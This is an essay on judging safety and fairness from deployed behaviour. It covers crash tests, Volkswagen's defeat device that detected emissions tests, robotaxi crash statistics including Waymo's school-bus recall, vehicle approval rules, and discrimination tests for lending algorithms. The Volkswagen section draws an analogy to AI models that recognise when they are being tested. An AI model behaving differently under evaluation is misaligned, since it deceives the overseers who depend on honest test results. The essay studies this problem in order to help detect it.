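Crash tests are based on a theory, but they still left out an important kind of crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, introduced its first frontal rating in 1995. In the test, a car hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h) with 40% of its front. The ratings predicted safety on the road reasonably well. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) cites a finding that drivers of cars rated good had 74% lower odds of dying in a head-on collision than drivers of cars rated poor. By 2012 virtually every car was earning a good rating, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes.

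IIHS studied those crashes and found that about a quarter of the ones that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings were small overlap crashes (*Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, IIHS, 2023). In these crashes, a front corner hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. The institute therefore added a test at the same speed in which only 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier. The barrier often misses the rails of the car's frame, so the passenger compartment and other structures have to absorb most of the energy.

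In August 2012 IIHS published results for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. It rated two good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The poor ones included the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 (Claims Journal, 2012).

The laws of mechanics still held, and engineers could use them to work out the effect of a lower speed. But a result at 40% overlap did not show what would happen at 25%, where the load takes a different path through the car. Engineers also could not use mechanics to work out how often drivers hit things with a corner of the car. IIHS learned that from records of real crashes, which are evidence of deployed behaviour. IIHS's senior vice president for vehicle research says in *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* that all the institute's tests begin this way. The researchers look for features that serious crashes share and current ratings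 miss.

IIHS updated its 40% overlap crash test to measure protection in the back seat. According to its *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*, all 15 cars in one group had good ratings in the original test, but most did not adequately protect a rear passenger's head and neck. IIHS also dropped its 20 mph whiplash test because nearly every new car did well in it. Insurance claims showed that people in cars with good ratings were still suffering whiplash, according to Jalopnik. The replacement test adds a run at 30 mph, and The Drive (2026) reports that only four of the first 18 small SUVs earned the top rating.

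In fairness to Stanovsky and colleagues, engineers who learned of a weakness generally knew how to fix it. In the small overlap test, about 10% of cars earned a good rating at first and 40% a poor one, but almost all now earn a good one. IIHS compared driver deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for drivers' characteristics. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The study counted all frontal crashes because federal records do not identify small overlap ones. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths, and the better designs made no difference in other crashes, those designs would have cut deaths in small overlap crashes by nearly half. This rough calculation suggests that the carmakers' changes protected people outside the laboratory.

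Carmakers also had a commercial reason to do well. According to Cicchino, sales of the S60, one of the two cars with a good rating, rose 41% at 158 Volvo dealers between the week before the announcement and the week after. Sales had been weak in the week before the announcement, though, and the rise was about 16% compared with the week before that.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

A manufacturer can also get a good result by making the car behave differently during the test. American regulators limit how much a diesel car may emit of the nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. To certify a model, a technician drives a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds, the FTP-75 cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed sequence makes results comparable between cars but also makes the test easy to recognise.

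Volkswagen installed software that recognised emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Steering wheel position helps identify a test because the car is on rollers, where its wheels turn but nobody steers. When the inputs matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. In normal driving it made them less effective, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). American law prohibits such software as a "defeat device".

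More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, which gave each car one failure rate in the laboratory and another on the road. Any number of clean laboratory runs would put a bound only on the first rate, and the car could still exceed the limit on every journey. Having regulators repeat the tests did not help either. ICCT (2015) (the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation) reported that American regulators ran confirmatory tests on about 15% of vehicles and European authorities ran none, but repeating the standard cycle triggers the same software. Evaluators of AI face a similar problem with models that can recognise a test.

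### The road measurements

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small project. ICCT wanted measurements of diesel cars in ordinary driving, and Horiba, which makes measuring instruments, contacted West Virginia University about it in November 2012. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recalled that the university proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

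Thompson, Carder and colleagues published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* in May 2014. They fitted portable analysers to three cars, which they called A, B and C, and drove them over set routes in California. Car A captured NOx in a trap that the engine had to regenerate, while B and C injected urea into the exhaust so that a catalyst could break the NOx down. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the limit in brackets.

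| Route | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Ontario to Los Angeles | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Hills near Mount Baldy | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (9.5) |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | no test |
| City, San Francisco | no test | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, as WVU Today (2015) later made clear. Both also went through the official cycle at the California Air Resources Board (CARB) certification laboratory, where A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and B 0.016, well within the limit.

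Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent explanations for the higher emissions on the road. A scan of each car's engine computer found no faults, and every car had covered less than 15,000 miles. The road runs began with a warm engine, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher, so the road emissions should have been lower. The portable analyser and the laboratory's instruments gave similar readings when both measured car B on the official cycle (0.015 and 0.018 grams per kilometre).

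Hard driving did not explain the excess well either. B emitted about 97% less than the limit in a laboratory run on a more aggressive cycle, but eight times the limit on the highway route. It averaged six times the limit on a trip of almost 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, although it complied on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

Thompson and colleagues did not allege fraud. They noted that B and C used similar technology but had very different emissions, and suggested that B's catalyst might be too small or that its controls might save urea so that drivers could refill less often. They rightly confined their conclusions to the three cars, since three cars on chosen routes are not a random sample and cannot show what the average diesel emits. But one car that passes in the laboratory and emits 19 times the limit in city traffic is enough to refute the claim that a laboratory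 pass ensures low emissions on the road.

### Road tests and disclosure of software

The road tests had revealed excess emissions but not their cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. CARB tested the cars again and found little improvement. CARB and the EPA then made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that three generations of its cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports.

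That admission supported a much wider conclusion than the road tests had. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reported that nearly half a million American cars had the software. Nobody needed to drive them all, because a fault in the software affects every car that runs it. On 2 November the EPA alleged that certain larger, 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2014 to 2016 also had defeat devices. On 19 November company officials told the agency that the problem extended to all the 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015). To establish this by measurement, investigators would have had to test cars from each of those years.

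Regulators then strengthened both kinds of scrutiny. A week after its first notice of violation, the EPA told carmakers in writing that it would add evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Such evaluations work best if manufacturers cannot predict them, because the standard cycle's predictability made it easy to cheat.

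The European Union made road tests part of the approval of new models, and had begun work on this before the scandal. When ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars in October 2014, most of the organisations that supplied the European data already belonged to a European Commission working group on real-driving tests. Under rules adopted in 2016, a new model had to pass a test on public roads from September 2017, with portable instruments and a mixture of city, country and motorway driving. At first it could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx. From January 2020 the multiple for new models was 1.43, to allow for error in the portable instruments. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 0.08 grams per kilometre, the road limit was therefore 0.168 grams per kilometre at first and about 0.114 later.

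Road tests also have gaps. Under the European rules, a test counts only if the temperature and altitude fall within set ranges, so a manufacturer could write software that weakens the emissions controls outside those ranges. The 2016 rules therefore also require manufacturers to tell the approval authority how their software varies the controls, under what conditions and why.

Disclosure alone would not have been enough, because American rules already required manufacturers to describe such software and Volkswagen left its defeat device out of its applications. Regulators need measurements from the road to check whether a manufacturer's description is complete, and the description helps them interpret those measurements. For example, if a car's emissions rise sharply on a cold morning, an inspector can check whether the manufacturer declared that the controls weaken in the cold, and whether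 this is necessary to protect the engine.

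## Driverless cars and the human driving test

Regulators have traditionally tested cars and drivers separately. Laboratories crash-test cars, and examiners ride with people applying for a licence. In a driverless car the driver is software, so regulators have to decide what it must do to get the equivalent of a licence.

In Great Britain, the practical test involves about 40 minutes of driving. The candidate reads a number plate from 20 metres away, drives on ordinary roads, and follows signs or a satnav for part of the route. The candidate fails if they make one serious or dangerous fault. Before taking the practical test, the candidate has to pass a theory test that includes spotting hazards in video clips.

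The drive is almost worthless as a statistical sample. At an average of 20 mph, the candidate covers about 13 miles. If they commit no serious faults, the rule of three implies only that they commit such faults less than about once every four miles. According to RAND, an American research organisation, Americans suffered 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. That is one injury every 1.3 million miles, the distance covered in about 100,000 driving tests.

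### Why a short test works for people

The examiner can rely on a short drive because the candidate has been developing many of the abilities it requires since infancy. A 17-year-old can already recognise a cyclist in the rain or a child half hidden by a van, judge how fast something is approaching, and move a hand or foot accurately in response. They also understand other people, so they expect a child to follow a ball into the road and know that a pedestrian looking at a phone may step off the kerb. The mark sheet lists none of these abilities, but the test checks that the candidate has combined them with new ones, such as steering, using mirrors and obeying signs.

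This is the stable, transferable competence that licensing exams assume. Experience supports the assumption, because millions of people have passed similar tests and most of them drive acceptably. Still, new drivers crash more often than experienced ones, and a test cannot show who will later drive drunk. Britain therefore monitors new drivers after the test and revokes the licence of anyone who collects six penalty points within two years of passing.

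Software that learned to drive from data lacks the everyday experience that people gain growing up. It may detect a pedestrian at night better than any person could and still mishandle a scene that a child would understand. An examiner who saw it drive well for 40 minutes would have little reason to assume that it could handle situations the test didn't cover.

One response is to test the abilities separately. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried out a proposed third-party driving test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 competencies they tested. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi, so the result cannot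 be applied to robotaxis, but it shows how a system can have some driving abilities without others. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. A list of 14 competencies could miss others, so the main alternative has been to count crashes over a very long distance.

### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

How long the distance must be depends on how rare the crashes are. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked this out for test drives. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If λ₀ is this human death rate per mile, the rule of three gives the distance n that a driverless fleet must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than people:

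n = 3.0 / λ₀ = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion, and with two, about 578 million. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet twice as safe has only a 22% chance. A death during those miles is therefore weak evidence that the fleet is dangerous.

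It takes much longer to show a modest improvement. If λ₁ is the fleet's true death rate, a standard approximation for the distance that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, is:

n = 6.2 × λ₁ / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one, this gives about 11 billion miles.

Evaluators can reach a conclusion sooner by counting less severe crashes, which are more common. The distance in the first formula is inversely proportional to the rate, so at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the distance falls to 3.9 million miles without an injury. A real fleet will injure some people over a longer distance, but evaluators can then compare the number of injuries with the number expected of human drivers.

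This shortcut works only if fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths. That is plausible, because a system that never drinks or texts avoids some of the main causes of both. But software could avoid minor collisions in city traffic and still, on rare occasions, fail to brake at high speed. Interval cancers raised the same problem in the Swedish mammography trial.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in several American cities. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

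The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question about deaths. Their calculation uses a national death rate that includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

Waymo did this analysis itself. It took its crash data from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, requires from operators of automated cars. For the human benchmark, it used police-reported crashes and official mileage data from the same areas. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

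The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on Waymo's counts and treat the human crash rate as exact, which is reasonable because people drive billions of miles in these cities, so the rate has little random error.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
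| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reduction varied with the type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It had 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, against 65. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions (88 against an expected 169), which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference was not statistically significant (9 against 13).

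In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, the insurers' research body that developed the small overlap crash test, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged from each description whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

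The study's abstract, in *Rise of the machines*, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. This suggests that in most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, the other driver hit the Waymo car.

The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. A single national percentage would mislead a city deciding whether to admit the cars.

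The IIHS study used independent methods but relied on Waymo's mileage data. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other operator because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that all studies of this kind face the same restriction. As a result, an operator has a published crash rate only if it chose to release its mileage. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, accept that an operator's own analysis may be necessary, since nobody else has the data, but want transparent methods and independent replication where feasible.

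### Roads, unreported crashes and software updates

A robotaxi could have a low crash rate just because it drives on easy roads. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, reports that this was a real concern in San Francisco, where the areas used for early testing had lower human crash rates than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser districts, and the human crash benchmark for the places they drove rose to over 30% above the county average.

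Waymo excludes motorways from the comparison and weights the human crash rate by the areas where its cars drive. The adjustment raises the benchmark in those areas, which favours Waymo, but it cannot account for most of the result. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the adjusted benchmark. If that benchmark were 30% too high, correcting it would still leave a reduction of 87%. The adjustment does not account for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

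Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. Waymo corrects for this in its injury comparison by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, an estimate from NHTSA. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. It does not correct the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries in this way, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

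Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people in the car to injure, but this is unlikely to explain much of Waymo's reduction in injuries. Airbags in a Waymo car deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injuries. The age of the other cars on the road doesn't explain much of it either. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

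Software updates are harder to deal with. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, although its software changed repeatedly over that time. Strictly, the count should restart with each update that might affect safety. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for a useful comparison, and that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology. The results have also been steady. A study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the current 82%. This is good evidence about the releases as a whole, but a fault that lasted two months would barely affect the combined figure.

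Waymo has the most evidence of deployed behaviour of any driverless car company, but it still depends on process when it decides whether to release new software. Before each release, it assesses the system against internal criteria and relies on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy. It uses the crash record later to check that process, not to approve the release.

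### Stopped school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses.

Waymo explained the cause of the school bus failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

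Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company corrected it in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

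Because there were no collisions, these incidents added nothing to Waymo's crash statistics. Even if one had injured a child, the total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 184, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%. Lin and colleagues describe how an evaluator can record an event accurately and still be wrong to treat it as a measure of a broader capability. Crashes per mile measure an important part of safe driving, but not whether a car obeys a rule that protects children from a rare and terrible crash.

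The fault also shows how a software driver differs from a licensed person. Changing one part of Waymo's software altered the effect of another existing part in thousands of cars at once, whereas a person who learns to predict traffic better does not forget to wait for a school bus. A reviewer reading a description of the update might have asked how it would affect the features for priority vehicles, though that question is much more obvious in hindsight. Testing the new software in simulated encounters with stopped school buses would probably have found the fault more reliably.

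*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes by late January 2026, some of them after the update meant to correct the problem. Cameras on the buses had recorded the passes, so the district did not depend on Waymo to notice them.

One of these incidents had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators. An evaluator who studied only the software would have missed this failure, because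 the deployed system includes the people who advise the car.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo has argued that it is safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. That may be true, but the figure does not establish it without the number of stopped buses that each group met. Waymo mentioned thousands of encounters a week for its own cars across the country but gave no equivalent figure for human drivers in Austin.

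In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening the inquiry does not mean that NHTSA has found that the correction failed.

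Waymo has since recalled its software for other specific faults. In May 2026 it reported that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to NHTSA, another recall concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Both situations are too rare to have much effect on an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

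### The United Nations approach

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal body approves an automated driving system before it goes into use. Many other countries require approval in advance, using technical rules written by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. The forum's approach to automated driving combines several kinds of evidence.

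An authority first audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for identifying hazards, controlling software changes and learning from incidents. The manufacturer also submits a safety case for the particular driving system, supported by its own tests and simulations. The authority then has the vehicle tested on a track, where testers can safely stage dangerous situations, and on public roads, where unplanned situations arise. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles in use and report safety problems.

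The track and road tests check the safety case, much as American regulators used road measurements to check Volkswagen's account of its diesels. They are too short to establish a crash rate. If the manufacturer claims in the safety case that the car stops for pedestrians at a crossing, and it fails to do so on the track, the authority has reason to doubt the simulations too. The approach is mainly what Coglianese and Lazer called management-based regulation, with tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Its weakness is that an auditor may approve good procedures at a company whose software is still unsafe, so monitoring after approval is essential. That monitoring would have to cover traffic violations as well as crashes to catch a fault like Waymo's.

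The first binding UN rule on the subject, Regulation 157, took effect in January 2021 and covers only automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. In some emergencies, the system must avoid any collision that a modelled human driver with a fixed reaction time and braking force could avoid.

The broader rules for automated driving were not yet in force in 2026. The UN's World Forum was scheduled to vote on them in June of that year. A new regulation takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the member countries, unless too many of them object, and then applies in the countries that adopt it. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement behind these approvals, so Waymo's American service would not need approval under it.

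### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences, so a car that repeatedly passed stopped school buses could fail even if it never hit anyone. As of 2026, the government planned to introduce the full approval scheme in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of driverless passenger services before then.

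The standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which is the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. To match Waymo's injury record, careful and competent drivers would need an injury crash rate below a fifth of that average. Nobody knows whether their rate is that low, because official mileage figures do not show how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

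Evaluators can instead compare the system with a model of a careful driver in the same situation, but they then have to decide how that driver would have behaved before the situation arose. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison seems to assume that the human driver was also travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past double-parked cars while children were arriving at school. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools at those hours.

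## Lending and hiring algorithms judged by their results

A refused loan is harder to judge than a robotaxi crash. A crash is a bad result whoever caused it, so evaluators can start by counting crashes. But a lender may be right to refuse a loan, and there is no record of whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Evaluators who suspect that a lending or hiring algorithm discriminates can compare its results between groups or inspect its inputs and decision rules.

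American courts have long heard discrimination claims based on results. A practice that looks neutral, such as an aptitude test, has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Disparate treatment means intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. To work in the company's best-paid departments, employees needed a high school diploma or passing scores on tests of mechanical aptitude and IQ. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet these requirements, according to *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025). The Court held that such requirements are unlawful unless the business needs them.

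In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work. The person suing must first show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that proves this still loses if it refused an equally effective alternative that had no such impact. A person can therefore start a case on the basis of results alone, but the outcome often depends on the employer's reasons for the practice.

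### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The usual statistic is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

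The four-fifths rule is simple to apply but unreliable for small employers. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and each has a 50% chance of selection. The impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time, even though there is no discrimination. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, this would almost never happen. The rule can also miss a substantial difference when selection rates are high. A tool that accepts 90% of men and 75% of women passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

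The impact ratio also does not adjust for qualifications. An evaluator can do so with a benchmark test, which compares groups' approval rates among applicants with the same credit score, income and savings. The test fails if the lender relies on a relevant factor missing from the evaluator's data, such as how long each applicant has held a job. Groups that differ on that factor will have different approval rates even when the lender treats everyone alike.

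### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test that does not require the evaluator to know what the lender knew about each applicant. The test compares how each group's approved loans turned out, rather than how often each group was approved. If borrowers from one group repay more often than others, the lender has apparently held that group to a higher standard and turned away applicants from it who were as good as those it accepted from other groups.

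Unfortunately, the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 0.80. Half the applicants in group A have a chance of 0.95 and the other half 0.82. In group B, 20% have a chance of 0.95 and 80% have 0.82. The lender accepts them all, and the repayment rates are:

A: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.885

B: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.846

The lender applied the same threshold to both groups: the marginal applicant, whom it only just accepts, has a 0.82 chance of repaying in each. Discrimination should be judged by that threshold. Group A nevertheless repays 88.5% of the time and group B 84.6%, because these averages include much safer borrowers and group A has more of them. The outcome test compares the averages, so it wrongly suggests that the lender favoured B, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

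More data would not help, because with 10,000 loans in each group the standard error of the difference would be about half a percentage point, and the 3.9-point gap would look conclusive. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives a similar example with a continuous range of risks, in which a single lending threshold of 50% produces repayment rates of 71% in one group and 64% in the other.

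The outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose the lender requires a repayment chance of at least 0.85 from a different group B, but only 0.80 from A. If three in sixteen of the B borrowers it accepts have a chance of 0.95 and the rest have 0.87, repayment is 88.5% in both groups. The test then detects no discrimination, although the lender rejects B applicants with a chance of 0.82 and accepts A applicants with the same chance.

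Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a threshold test that estimates both the distribution of risk in each group and the threshold applied to that group. They used it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) objects that the threshold test requires considerable statistical knowledge, which discourages practitioners from adopting it.

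Part of this problem is easier when an algorithm makes the decisions. Investigators have to estimate a police officer's threshold from thousands of stops, but a bank's threshold is a number in its software, so an inspector with access can read it and see whether it is the same for both groups.

That would settle the matter only if the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Suppose the model underestimates every B applicant's chance of repaying by 0.05. With the threshold at 0.80 for everyone, B applicants would need a true chance of 0.85 to be approved. The inspector could discover this by comparing scores with repayments, since B borrowers with a score of 0.90 would repay 95% of the time. The inspector would need the lender's records of scores and repayments, and the comparison would still provide no direct evidence about the applicants the lender refused.

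### Rules before, during and after the lender's choice

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024), a chapter circulated by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, classifies rules by the stage of an algorithm's development they target. Ex-ante rules apply before training and may, for example, forbid a lender to use race as an input. Ex-interim rules apply to the trained model before the lender uses it. Ex-post rules apply to the results of its use, such as differences in lending rates between groups.

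A ban on an input is easy to check, but a combination of other inputs can stand in for the banned one. Software can also pick up unintended patterns. The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reports that Amazon developed a tool to scan CVs and abandoned it after finding that it favoured men for technical jobs. The tool did so partly because it compared candidates with the company's mostly male technical staff.

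Ex-post rules, which judge a lender only by results, risk punishing it for "bad luck rather than bad decisions", because a lender controls its algorithm but not the economy or who applies for loans. Making more loans does not remove this risk, since a recession affects many borrowers at once and can leave a lender with a million loans as exposed as one with a thousand.

Gillis and colleagues see an opportunity to test lending models at the interim stage, because a trained model exists as a file, whereas a loan officer's judgement is never fully written down before the officer uses it. A regulator could run the model on chosen applicants, much as bank supervisors test whether a bank would survive a hypothetical crisis. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a related approach, which examines individual hiring decisions by asking what would have changed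 them and treats the answers as evidence for a human reviewer. Tests of this kind examine how a model behaves, but not yet how it behaves in deployment.

A numerical example in the chapter shows how an interim check can help. A lender chooses between a risky algorithm that lends to many people and a conservative one that lends only to safe borrowers. The payoffs depend on whether the economy turns out to be stable.

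| Algorithm | Lender's profit, stable | Lender's profit, unstable | Regulator's payoff, stable | Regulator's payoff, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The training data give the lender a signal, which is favourable three times in four. If it is favourable, the economy has a two-thirds chance of being stable. If it is unfavourable, the economy is certain to be unstable. Without regulation, the lender always chooses the risky algorithm, because it is more profitable in either case, and the regulator's average payoff is 2.

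Suppose the regulator imposes a loss of 6 on the lender whenever the lender uses the risky algorithm in an unstable economy. After a favourable signal, the lender's expected profit is then (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × (−6) = 2 from the risky algorithm and (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1 = 3 from the conservative one. The lender therefore chooses the conservative algorithm even when the regulator would want it to lend more. The regulator's payoff stays at 2, and the lender's average profit falls from 4 to 2.5.

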